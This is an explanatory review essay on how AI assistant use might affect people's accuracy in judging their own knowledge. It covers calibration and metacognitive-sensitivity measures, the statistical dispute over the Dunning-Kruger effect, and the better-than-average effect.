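# Can repeated use of conversational AI make people worse at judging their own knowledge and ability?

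## What it means to judge one's own ability accurately

Self-assessment is a person's judgment of what they know or can do. Psychologists measure its accuracy by comparing the judgment with a test result. Conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer questions and draft text, complicate the comparison because part of what a user produces is now the assistant's work. For example, an accountant might spend a year answering clients' tax questions with an assistant's help. Her employer then asks how many of twenty such questions she would get right without it, and she says fifteen. If she takes the test and gets eleven, she has overestimated her score by four questions. It is much harder to tell whether using the assistant contributed to that error, because she might have made the same estimate and got the same score before she started using it.

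### Three things a user can misjudge

The employer asked about her unaided ability (what she can do without the assistant or an equivalent). He could also have asked about her assisted performance (how well she does with the assistant) or the assistant's reliability (how often it is right when nobody corrects it). In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked all three questions of people who had worked through law-school admission problems with ChatGPT.

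A person can get one of the three judgments wrong and the others right. An accountant who overlooks the assistant's mistakes will overestimate her assisted score, but she may still judge her own knowledge of tax law accurately. A colleague who checks every answer may know the assistant's error rate very well and yet have lost track of his own skill, since he no longer works anything out from scratch. A study of one judgment therefore gives little evidence about the other two. For instance, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in an assistant's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These people misjudged the assistant, but they could still have been accurate about what they would score alone.

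The judgments may influence one another, though. Koch argues that without tools, output tracks competence fairly closely. A novice's essay reads like one, and the novice can see that. With an assistant, a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's, and a person who judges their own skill by how the result looks will then overestimate it. This argument comes from a conceptual review and still needs data that test it directly.

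Calibration harm over repeated use means a lasting decline, caused by using an assistant, in how accurately people judge their unaided ability. Evidence that users are overconfident is not enough to establish this. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, examines a similar problem for skill among people who check online claims with AI help. If their scores drop when the tool is removed, the drop measures what the tool was contributing, not skill loss or dependence. To learn how earlier use affected people, a researcher has to test them later, on new material and without the tool, and compare them with people who spent the time differently. A group that practised with AI can score lower than a group that practised alone even if both improved, so showing that anyone got worse also requires a comparable measurement from before. The same requirements apply to studies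 of self-assessment.

### Confidence in one answer and in a whole test

Metacognition is monitoring and directing one's own thinking, which includes judging how likely one is to be right. Researchers usually measure this judgment by asking people to rate their confidence after each question. Calibration is how closely those ratings match the share of answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated person gives many answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. The calibration gap is a cruder measure, calculated as mean confidence minus mean accuracy in percentage points. If the accountant's confidence averages 75% and she gets 55% of the answers right, her gap is +20, and a positive gap means overconfidence.

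Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, stress that it is easy to conflate with the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Someone can be far too confident overall and still feel noticeably less sure about the answers that turn out wrong. It is also possible to have no overall gap but be unable to tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

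In the question about twenty problems, the employer asked for a single estimate of a total. Such estimates are easy to collect, and much of the older literature relies on them, including the work that began the dispute over whether the least skilled overrate themselves most. But a single number provides no measure of sensitivity. Fleming and Lau give the example of a person who rates their memory on a scale of one to ten. If the rating is well above what tests show, the person may be unaware of their lapses or may simply dislike giving themselves a low mark, and the rating alone is not enough to tell which.

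Item-by-item confidence has a weakness too, and it comes out once "overconfidence" is broken into parts. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found three different things in the literature under that name:

- Overestimation is believing one's own score or ability is higher than it is. A student who got three of ten quiz questions right and thinks she got five has overestimated.
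- Overplacement is believing one ranks higher among other people than one does, as when a student thinks hers was the best score in the class and half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. When researchers ask for a range that has a 90% chance of containing, say, the length of the Nile, the true figure falls inside less than half the time.

By their count, roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and only 5% overplacement. About three quarters of the overestimation studies measured confidence item by item, and at that level overestimation and overprecision are the same thing. A person who is 95% sure of her answers to two-option questions but gets only 70% right has both overrated her performance and been too certain of what she knows. An estimate of the total score can separate the two, since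 a student can guess too high a score while admitting she might be off by several points. Researchers therefore have good reason to collect both item-by-item confidence and estimates of the total, as Fernandes and colleagues did.

As a task gets easier, overestimation tends to fall and overplacement tends to rise. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people are vain. People have imperfect information about how they did and worse information about how others did, so they rely on what they expected beforehand, especially when guessing about others. Suppose a student expects everyone to get five out of ten on a quiz, but it turns out to be hard and everyone, including her, gets two. She senses that she did badly but isn't sure how badly, so she guesses three for herself. She knows less about the others, so she guesses four for them. She has overestimated her score and placed herself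 below average. On an easy quiz where everyone gets eight, the same reasoning leads her to guess seven for herself and six for the others, so she underestimates her score and places herself above average. An assistant that makes hard tasks easy could likewise reduce overestimation and increase overplacement.

### Scoring a set of confidence ratings

The standard way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence in each answer, as a number between 0 and 1, and the result, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. People get their best expected score by stating the confidence they actually have. For example, someone who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 on it by saying 70%, compared with 0.30 by claiming certainty and 0.25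 by saying 50%.

Consider two users who each answer ten open-ended questions. User A is 70% confident in every answer and gets seven right. The seven right answers contribute 0.3² = 0.09 each and the three wrong ones 0.7² = 0.49 each, for a total of 2.10 and a Brier score of 0.21. User B is 100% confident in seven answers, all of them right, and 0% confident in the other three, all of them wrong, so the Brier score is zero. Both users have a mean confidence of 70%, an accuracy of 70% and a calibration gap of zero. If asked only how many they got right, both could have correctly said seven. But only user B can tell which three answers to look up.

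A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where the difference lies:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are correct. It depends only on p and is highest when p is one half. Reliability and resolution are calculated after grouping the answers by stated confidence. Reliability is the squared difference between each group's stated confidence and its share correct, averaged over all answers. Resolution is the squared difference between each group's share correct and the overall share correct, averaged in the same way. The name "reliability" is misleading because a larger value is worse, and Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest that "miscalibration" would be a better name.

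Two more users make the arithmetic easier to follow. User C, adapted from an example in Fleming and Lau, gets six of ten answers right. She reports 90% confidence in each of those six and 80% in each of the four she gets wrong. User D reports 100% confidence in five answers, three of which are right, and 40% in five others, four of which are right.

| User | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
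| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| C | 60% | +26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| D | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

User C does badly on the gap and worse than user A on the Brier score, but her confidence perfectly separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Her only problem is how she uses the scale, and anyone who knew her habits could read "90%" as right and "80%" as wrong. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* states that reliability equals the amount by which the Brier score would fall if each stated confidence were replaced with the share of answers actually correct at that level. This replacement would remove all of user C's 0.26 and leave user A's score unchanged.

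User D shows that a calibration gap of zero can be misleading. He is overconfident on one half of the test and underconfident on the other, so the errors cancel. He is right more often when he feels unsure than when he feels sure. Resolution does not reveal this reversal because squaring discards the direction, so a small positive value does not prove even weak self-knowledge.

With only ten answers, these figures are just illustrations. Real ratings are spread over the whole scale, so an analyst has to round them into groups first. Merkle and Hartman note that the resulting estimates of the components are biased. Merkle and Hartman also add up the squares for both possible outcomes, right and wrong, which doubles every number, so Brier scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.

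The uncertainty term in the Brier score deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of AI. If an assistant raises a user's accuracy from 70% to 90%, and his stated confidence on every answer also goes from 70% to 90%, his Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.09. The score improves only because more of his answers are right, and he still cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

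### Why measures of sensitivity try to correct for performance

The simplest measure of sensitivity is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls this "discrimination". The difference is 0 points for user A, 100 for B and 10 for C. C's low figure understates her sensitivity because it reflects how little of the scale she uses. Fleming and Lau find similar faults in the common correlation measures, which shift with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings.

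They prefer the area under the type 2 ROC curve, a measure from signal detection research that depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, counting ties as half. User A scores 0.5, which means no sensitivity. B and C both score 1, and D scores 0.38.

Even this measure changes with task performance. Imagine someone who has to say which of two patches is brighter but cannot see any difference. Half of her answers will be right, all by luck. Nothing in her mind distinguishes the lucky answers from the unlucky ones, so her sensitivity must be zero however good she is at monitoring herself. As the patches become easier to tell apart, she gets more information about them, which she can also use to recognize when she has probably made a mistake. This complicates the question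 of lasting harm, because if a year of using an assistant weakened the accountant's knowledge of tax law, her sensitivity would probably fall too, even if her capacity for self-monitoring were unchanged.

Meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") attempts to correct for this. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well a person tells two kinds of stimulus apart, in units of the noise in their perception. A d′ of 1 corresponds to roughly 69% correct in a two-choice task. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a perfect self-monitor would have needed to produce confidence ratings as informative as the person's own. Because the two measures share the same units, one can be divided by the other, and Fleming and Lau call the ratio meta-d′/d′ metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence used all the information behind their choices, and Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean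 that 30% of that information was lost.

The most thorough check of this correction on real data is *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025), which put 17 measures through the same tests on six large datasets. Uncorrected meta-d′ rose by an average of 2.47 standard deviations from hard to easy conditions, where 0.8 already counts as a large effect. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ fell by only 0.18, a slight overcorrection, which suggests that it removes most of the effect of task difficulty. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, which some researchers do instead, overcorrected more, by 0.58.

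The ratio is noisy, however. In the one dataset that tested people on several days (70 participants over six days), the agreement between a person's ratios on different days was 0.42, where 1 is perfect, even with 400 trials a day. With 50 trials it was 0.16. The agreement for average confidence stayed above 0.86 regardless of the number of trials. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for studies of individual differences, and observes that low agreement is less of a problem when researchers compare conditions within the same people. Even so, a twenty-question test given before and after a year of AI use would be much too short to measure one accountant's efficiency.

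A more basic objection is that the ratio may rest on a wrong theory of how people form confidence. *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) reports simulations in which the ratio was free of performance effects under only one account, in which people draw fresh evidence for the confidence rating, separate from the evidence behind the choice. Under each of five other accounts, performance affected the ratio in at least some settings, sometimes negligibly and sometimes a great deal. The evidence so far is against the favourable account. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, Rausch fitted it and ten rivals to 13 experiments, and at least one rival fitted better in every experiment. Rausch concludes that the field's reliance on the ratio is misplaced.

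That seems a little strong given Rahnev's results, in which performance had only a small effect on the corrected ratio. But those results came from two-choice tasks in which only the difficulty of the stimulus changed. The correction may not hold equally well when a person's skill has changed over months, and if two groups differ in accuracy, a difference in their ratios is weak evidence that they differ in self-monitoring. Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues (2026) report an alternative efficiency measure that overall performance did not affect in a game where the rewards kept shifting. That game is closer to real learning, but it is only one task.

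Most of these corrected measures work only for two-choice tasks, but people can guess correctly when they have options to pick from. In *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021) examine how lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests distort measures of sensitivity, and how this distortion differs between low and high performers. Open questions, like those in the worked example, largely avoid this problem and are closer to what people ask an assistant. A researcher who uses them can compute the calibration gap, the Brier score and the area under the curve, but cannot use meta-d′ and needs another way to account for differences in performance.

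### Declining to answer

A person can also respond to doubt by saying "I don't know". Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat (2014) describe two steps in which people first assess how likely a candidate answer is to be correct (monitoring) and then decide whether to report it (control). A person can also give a coarser answer, such as "in the 1930s" when the question asks for a year. Each of these choices depends on a judgment about one's own knowledge, even when no one asks for confidence as a percentage.

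Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, showed that people who are free to withhold answers report much more accurately than people who must answer everything, though they generally report less. How much their accuracy improves depends on their incentive to be accurate and how effective their monitoring is. The two users from the worked example show why monitoring matters, since they know the same number of answers and have the same calibration gap but can earn different scores. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and a blank scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. User B leaves three blanks and scores seven. User A, at 70% on every question, should leave them all blank and score zero, because answering them all would score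 minus two.

Deciding whether to ask an assistant is much like deciding whether to skip a question, since both can draw on a judgment of what one knows. An accountant who looks up only the questions she would have got wrong is using her metacognition well, while one who looks up everything never has to use it. Skipped questions also complicate measurement, because people who leave the doubtful ones blank will look more accurate than they are. Researchers usually address this by asking people to answer every question and rate their confidence in each answer, then asking separately whether they would have given that answer if they had been free to skip the question.

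## Do the least skilled overrate themselves most? The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect

The Dunning-Kruger effect, the best-known claim about self-assessment, is that people who are bad at something overrate themselves most because they know too little to see how bad they are. If this is right, a person who loses skill may also lose the means of noticing the loss, so a decline caused by an AI assistant would be hard for the user to detect. But the most famous evidence for the effect is a chart, and luck alone can produce part of the pattern it shows. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how much of the effect remains after accounting for luck.

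### The Cornell studies

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave four tests to undergraduates at Cornell University. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and scored higher the closer their ratings came to those of professional comedians. Another 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission guide, and 84 answered 20 grammar questions. The last 140 worked on ten problems that each showed four cards and asked which ones had to be turned over to test a stated rule. After each test, the students estimated their percentile rank among their peers, where 50 is average. After the last three tests, they also guessed how many questions they had got right.

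Kruger and Dunning then sorted the students into quarters by score and plotted each quarter's actual percentile next to the percentile its students had estimated. Across all four studies, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd.

| Test | Quarter | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Number right | Estimated number right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
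| Logic (20 questions) | Bottom | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| Logic | Top | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar (20 questions) | Bottom | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| Grammar | Top | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Card problems (10) | Bottom | 13 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| Card problems | Top | 90 | 79 | 10 | just under 9 |

On the logic test, the worst quarter thought they had got slightly more questions right than the best quarter did.

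Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that in some fields, doing a task and judging it require the same knowledge. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and not notice. Kruger and Dunning did not expect this to hold in every field. A bad golfer can see the ball land in the wrong place, and hardly anyone believes they can translate Slovenian proverbs without having learned the language.

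Two further experiments tested the explanation. In one, students from the top and bottom quarters on the grammar test came back to grade five other students' answers. The grades the bottom quarter gave correlated 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the top quarter. Seeing other students' work led the top quarter to raise their own ranking, but the bottom quarter did not lower theirs. The top quarter's change suggests that they had underrated themselves because they assumed everyone else had done well.

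In the other, half of the students who had done the card problems spent about ten minutes learning how to solve them, and then everyone marked their own test. Trained students in the bottom quarter correctly judged 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for untrained students in that quarter. The trained students' average guess at their score fell from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students' rose from 5.8 to 6.3.

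The top quarter solved every card problem and the bottom quarter solved almost none, a gap too wide for luck to be a likely explanation. More likely, the bottom quarter applied the same wrong method each time and had no reason to doubt it. The training results show that knowledge helps people see their mistakes. They are weaker evidence that missing knowledge explains the overestimation on other tests, where people who do badly often know they are guessing.

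### How luck produces the same chart

Low scores tend to include bad luck, so people who score very low once usually score closer to the average the next time. This is regression to the mean, and it also affects comparisons between scores and self-estimates. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, set out the problem algebraically. Suppose a test score is the sum of skill and luck, and everyone knows their own skill exactly and gives it as their estimate:

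score = skill + luck

estimate = skill

estimate − score = −luck

A person with bad luck gets a lower score and, for the same reason, a larger apparent overestimate. Across many people, the slope of the apparent overestimate on the score is therefore negative. It equals minus the variance of luck divided by the variance of scores. Test reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill (it has nothing to do with the "reliability" term in the Brier score), so the slope can also be written as

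slope = test reliability − 1

With a reliability of 0.7, the slope is −0.3. People who score 20 points below the mean are, on average, only 14 points below it in skill, and bad luck accounts for the other 6. If they correctly estimate that they are 14 points below, a researcher who compares this estimate with their scores will conclude that they overestimate themselves by 6 points. People who score 20 points above the mean will appear to underestimate themselves by 6 points, even though their estimates are also unbiased.

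Luck also distorts the measurement when people really are biased. If overconfidence changes by b for each additional point of skill, the formula becomes

slope = test reliability × (1 + b) − 1

A true slope of −0.3 on the same test would show up as −0.51. Two groups can therefore have different measured slopes just because the test is more reliable in one of them. Such a difference in reliability could help explain reports that the effect vanishes among people using AI.

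Kruger and Dunning considered regression but argued that it couldn't fully explain their results. If it did, the top quarter should underestimate by as much as the bottom quarter overestimates, but the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large. However, regression combined with a general tendency to rate oneself highly can produce the same imbalance. Suppose everyone in the example adds 6 points to their estimate. The low scorers now appear to overestimate by 12 points and the high scorers appear perfectly accurate, although everyone is overconfident by the same amount.

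Limits on the scale also make low scorers overrate themselves on average. Someone at the 5th percentile can overrate themselves by 94 points but underrate themselves by only 5, so random errors will average out as overestimation. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, argue that these limits are enough to explain the whole effect. They asked 665 economics students in Moscow, halfway through a statistics exam, to predict their grade out of 100. Their model treats each prediction as the actual grade plus random error, kept within the scale, and they report that it reproduces the students' predictions almost perfectly. However, the model matches the observed curve closely only if the errors have a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the real differences between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of 13. With errors as small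 as the real ones, the limits would seldom affect students who weren't already close to them.

A rough calculation from the Cornell figures suggests that luck could explain the grammar results but not the logic results. If people knew their own skill, their estimates would rise with their scores at a rate equal to the test's reliability. On the grammar test, the top quarter got 7.2 more questions right than the bottom quarter and estimated 4.0 more, so luck could explain the pattern if the test's reliability was about 0.56, which is quite plausible for 20 questions. On the logic test, the estimates did not rise with scores at all. Luck could explain this only if the test did not measure skill at all, so the students must have been badly informed about how they had done.

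### Sensible guesses from people who know little about themselves

Being badly informed about one's own ability does not always create the Dunning-Kruger pattern. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, simulated people taking a perfectly accurate test with no upper or lower limit. Adding large random errors to the self-estimates did not make low scorers overestimate themselves on average, because the errors cancelled out. The pattern did appear when the simulated people placed themselves closer to the average than they really were.

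It can be reasonable for people to assume they are about average until they have enough evidence otherwise. A person who has never played darts should expect to be about average among beginners. After three bad throws she should lower her estimate a little, and only after many more should she conclude that she is terrible. If she really is terrible, she will overestimate her ability until then, and a talented beginner will underestimate his for the same reason, even though both are equally good at learning from evidence.

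Greenberg and Cobeta also tested 1,817 people in the United States on intelligence tasks and asked how many out of 100 people of their age and gender they would beat on an IQ test. The lowest-scoring quarter put themselves at the 63rd percentile and the highest-scoring quarter at the 70th. A simulation in which people guessed close to the average and then added 6 IQ points matched the trend in these answers almost exactly. The average pattern is therefore little evidence that unskilled people are especially bad at judging their own ability, although the match does not prove that people reason as the simulation assumed.

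The overestimation in these simulations is also real, unlike the kind that luck produces. The darts player believes she is better than she is, whereas the unlucky test-taker knew her own skill and only looked overconfident.

### Taking the luck out

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, were the first to try to remove the artifact. When they repeated the experiment, low scorers' errors were no longer larger than high scorers' after they statistically removed either regression to the mean or people's general tendency to rate themselves highly. None of the psychological variables they tested explained the link between low scores and inflated estimates.

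Krueger and Mueller used one test to measure skill and another to calculate overestimation, so that luck on a single test could not affect both. This removes the false slope, but luck on the first test still places some skilled people among the unskilled and some unskilled people among the skilled. As a result, the measured slope is roughly the true slope multiplied by the test's reliability. Feld and colleagues point out that the difficult test correlated only 0.17 with a retest, and the easy one 0.56. A true slope of −0.3 would have appeared as about −0.05 on the difficult test, so Krueger and Mueller's failure to find a slope is weak evidence that there was none.

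Dunning and Kruger replied in 2008, with Ehrlinger and others. Their paper, *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware*, added studies in more realistic settings and concluded that the effect survived a correction for measurement error. According to Feld and colleagues, this correction divided the slope by the test's reliability but still used the same score to measure skill and to calculate overestimation. If so, it enlarged the artifact. In the example where nobody is biased, it would change the slope from −0.3 to −0.43 (−0.3 divided by 0.7).

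Feld and colleagues' own method uses a second measure of skill as what economists call an instrument. They asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict their grade, on a scale from 0 to 10, four weeks before an exam, with a chance of a gift voucher for accurate predictions. They had complete data for 67 students. To separate skill from luck on the exam, they used only the part of the exam grade that each student's first-year average could predict. That average came from about eight courses, which students had finished at least eight months earlier, so luck on the exam could hardly have affected it. (A chess or bridge rating, which pools far more games, would contain less luck still.)

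The uncorrected slope was −0.77 and the corrected one −0.60, so about a fifth of the apparent effect was an artifact. The two figures together imply that the exam had a reliability of about 0.58. According to the corrected equation, a student at the 10th percentile of skill was overconfident by about 1.8 grade points, while one at the 90th was underconfident by about 0.2. (The working paper prints 1.41 for the first student, which does not follow from its own coefficients.)

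The sample was small and came from one course, and the correction fails if good luck in the first year made some students lastingly more confident. Feld and colleagues expect that problem to be minor and to make the effect look weaker than it is. Their result is good evidence that the less able students overrated themselves more, but it doesn't explain why. A slope of −0.60 means that students' expectations rose by only 0.4 points for each point of skill. That would also happen if students all stayed close to a common expectation, even if they didn't differ in insight.

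### Judging a skill and guessing a score

These corrections treat luck as noise, which is right when the question is whether people misjudge their skill. But Kruger and Dunning also asked students how many questions they had just got right, and luck affects that number. A student who knows that the test happened to cover her favourite topics should raise her estimate of her score.

Feld and colleagues deal with this by dividing luck into a part that people know about after the test and a part that they don't. A student may know that she prepared for the wrong questions but not whether her blind guesses were right. If nobody is biased, only the unknown part creates a false slope. With a reliability of 0.7 and half of the luck known, people who score 20 points below the mean appear to overestimate by 3 points instead of 6. When the unskilled really are overconfident, luck they know about can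 make the pattern look weaker than it is. An uncorrected chart of estimates made after a test can therefore overstate or understate their overconfidence.

The accountant who predicted fifteen right answers and got eleven overestimated her score by four, but she may still have judged her knowledge of tax law accurately if the twenty questions happened to fall on her weak areas. An employer who wants to know whether she understands her own limits needs a longer test or a second one.

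### Are low scorers worse at spotting their own mistakes?

If everyone relies on prior expectations to the same degree and judges their own work equally well, a plot of self-estimates against skill should show points scattered evenly around a straight line. If the unskilled have less insight, their estimates should be more scattered and the line should bend. Gignac and Zajenkowski tested both predictions in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), using IQ scores and self-ratings from 929 people. The line was straight, and the correlation between IQ and how far people's self-ratings fell from the line was −0.05, which is practically zero.

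Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this result may come from how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the self-ratings. People rated their intelligence by marking one of 25 boxes, and the two researchers spread the boxes evenly over IQs from 40 to 160. Someone who marked box 20 received a self-estimated IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people exceed. Hiller thinks this person more likely meant that they were smarter than about 80% of people, which corresponds to an IQ of 112. If so, the conversion would make errors in the self-estimates too small at the low end and too large at the high end, hiding the difference the researchers were testing for. Hiller did not rerun the analysis and concedes that nobody knows how people understood the boxes, so the result remains uncertain. Asking people for a percentile or a score would have been better.

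Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, asked people to estimate their own scores. They repeated the grammar and logic studies online with about 3,500 people each, enough to compare people at each score instead of grouping them into quarters. Their model describes someone who starts with a belief about their own ability, judges whether each answer was right, and updates the belief using Bayes' rule. These judgments are sometimes wrong, and an error rate of 0.5 would make them no better than a coin toss.

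Jansen and colleagues compared two versions of the model, one in which everyone has the same error rate and one in which the rate is higher for people with lower scores, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation requires. Both versions predict that low scorers overestimate, and their predictions look almost the same on a chart that divides people into quarters by score. But the second version fitted the individual scores better in both studies. Its error rate fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score in grammar, and from 0.50 to 0.35 in logic.

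The statistical evidence for the second version is strong, but it fits the data only slightly better. Letting the error rate vary reduced the model's total squared error by about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. The version in which everyone is equally bad at judging their answers already produced most of the overestimation. The two versions also differ most at extreme scores, which few people got. So low scorers are probably somewhat worse at spotting mistakes, but this explains only a small part of their overestimation.

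In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a conference abstract, Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026) had 383 students judge each of their answers on a 20-question English test and then estimate their total score. Low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, which Coutinho and colleagues take as support for Kruger and Dunning. However, the test was multiple choice, and lucky guesses make up a larger share of low performers' right answers, which may partly explain why their confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

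In a Nautilus interview, *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning reports that experts are better than novices at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones, but are more confident than novices when they are wrong. Novices can still overestimate themselves more, because they make more mistakes. A novice who gets twelve of twenty questions wrong, and feels 70% sure of each of those answers, will count about eight of them as right. An expert who gets four wrong, and feels 80% sure of each, will count about three as right.

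In the same interview, Dunning says that standard corrections for regression weaken the effect only a little, which is consistent with Feld and colleagues' result. He also responds to a study in which high performers were no better at judging their work once the researchers had statistically separated that ability from performance. He says the two are not separate in real life, and that the 1999 paper proposed that expertise improves both. He has a point. Measures that correct for performance, such as the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, can show whether people with the same knowledge differ in self-monitoring. But Kruger and Dunning claim that people miss their mistakes because they lack knowledge, so a correction that removes differences in knowledge also removes the effect they describe. If they claim only this, however, the unskilled have no separate defect of self-awareness.

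### The claim that the most able are the most overconfident

The latest challenge, *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (Dawson and de Meza, 2026), proposes that overconfidence evolved as a signal of ability. Excessive self-belief leads to bad decisions, but these harm capable people less, so others have some reason to take overconfidence as a sign of competence. The theory predicts the reverse of the Dunning-Kruger effect, with more able people being more overconfident. According to a University of Bath announcement, the data show this pattern once the statistics are corrected.

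In a popular article, *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), Dawson and de Meza explain the idea behind the correction. They start by grouping people by the score they expected rather than the score they got, so bad luck on the test is no more common in one group than another. They reanalysed an earlier replication with several thousand participants, using a version of this method that treats randomness in scores and in predictions equally. People with high expectations did better on the test and were also more overconfident.

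The second step is necessary because grouping by expectation creates its own artifact. Some people are in the high-expectation group only because they guessed too high, so the group will look overconfident even if errors are random.

Grouping people by the score they expect, rather than the score they get, also answers a different question. Suppose six people take a ten-question test that involves no luck. Three of them score 4, having guessed 5, 5 and 8. The other three score 8, having guessed 6, 8 and 8. Grouped by score, the weaker three overestimate by 2 points on average and the stronger three underestimate by about 0.7. Grouped by guess, the three lowest guessers are accurate on average, while the three who guessed 8 did better on the test but overestimate by about 1.3. The same results therefore show both that the least skilled overrate themselves most and that the most confident do.

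The claim about ability therefore depends on how the correction treats random error. If it treats scores and estimates equally by assuming the same amount of random error in both, the result depends on which varies more. In Jansen and colleagues' grammar study, estimates had a standard deviation of 3.91 and scores 3.40, and the logic study was similar. Under that assumption, estimates must rise by more than one point for each point of skill, which makes the most able the most overconfident. In Feld and colleagues' data, expected grades had a standard deviation of 0.86 and actual grades 2.01, so the same assumption would give the traditional result that the least able are the most overconfident.

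Equal error is a questionable assumption, because people's opinions of themselves differ for many reasons unrelated to skill. If this variation is larger than the variation luck causes in test scores, the correction will exaggerate how steeply confidence rises with ability. Feld and colleagues' method does not need the assumption, since random errors in the estimates average out among people of the same skill. Their approach seems better for testing whether the unskilled overrate themselves more, although a much larger study should repeat it.

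### What survives under each explanation

If luck explained the whole chart, the least skilled would not misjudge their ability at all. The corrected result from Maastricht and the card problems at Cornell both count against that explanation. Luck is still a good reason to distrust any study that sorts people by a single short test and uses the same scores to measure their self-knowledge.

If people mainly rely on prior expectations, the unskilled overrate themselves only because their expectations are further from the truth, and better information should help them as much as anyone. This explanation accounts for most of the pattern in the large replications. Kruger and Dunning's explanation adds that people who lack knowledge also get less information from reviewing their own work. The evidence for this is strong on the card problems and modest on ordinary tests of grammar and logic. If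 Dawson and de Meza are right, confidence is still a useful sign of ability, but the most confident people's self-ratings should be adjusted down the most. This last point is compatible with the other explanations.

None of these studies followed people who were losing a skill. The closest was the training on the card problems, which raised skill within a single session. But the explanation based on expectations implies that the accountant could become overconfident even if she remained as good as ever at judging her own answers. This would happen if her knowledge of tax law faded over a year and nothing prompted her to revise her opinion of it.

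## When rating oneself above average is a mistake and when it is not

Most people rate themselves above the middle when they compare themselves with others, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. People who are unsure of their own ability can reach such a rating by sound reasoning, so the effect alone does not prove that they reasoned badly, even though only half of a group can be in its top half. This matters because researchers have begun to use such ratings to measure how AI assistants affect users' self-image.

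### The size of the effect

*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples from 124 published articles, covering about 965,000 people. In most of the studies, people either rated themselves on a scale with the average person at the midpoint or rated themselves and the average person separately. The typical self-rating was 0.78 standard deviations above average. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 78% of people rate themselves above average.

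The effect was larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51). In seven samples that covered both easy and hard abilities, it was 1.10 for the easy ones and −0.52 for the hard ones, meaning that people rated themselves below average at hard things. Zell and colleagues found little sign of publication bias. Under their most severe assumption about it, the overall effect fell to 0.50 and the effect for abilities to 0.09. The evidence is therefore less secure for abilities, which matter most here, than for the effect as a whole.

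### How a majority can be right to think they are probably above average

Most people in a group can be above average if "average" means the mean. If nine people score 50 on a test and a tenth scores 0, nine of the ten are above the mean. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about the median, which splits a group in half. But Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that even when a majority rate themselves above the median, they may have made no mistake.

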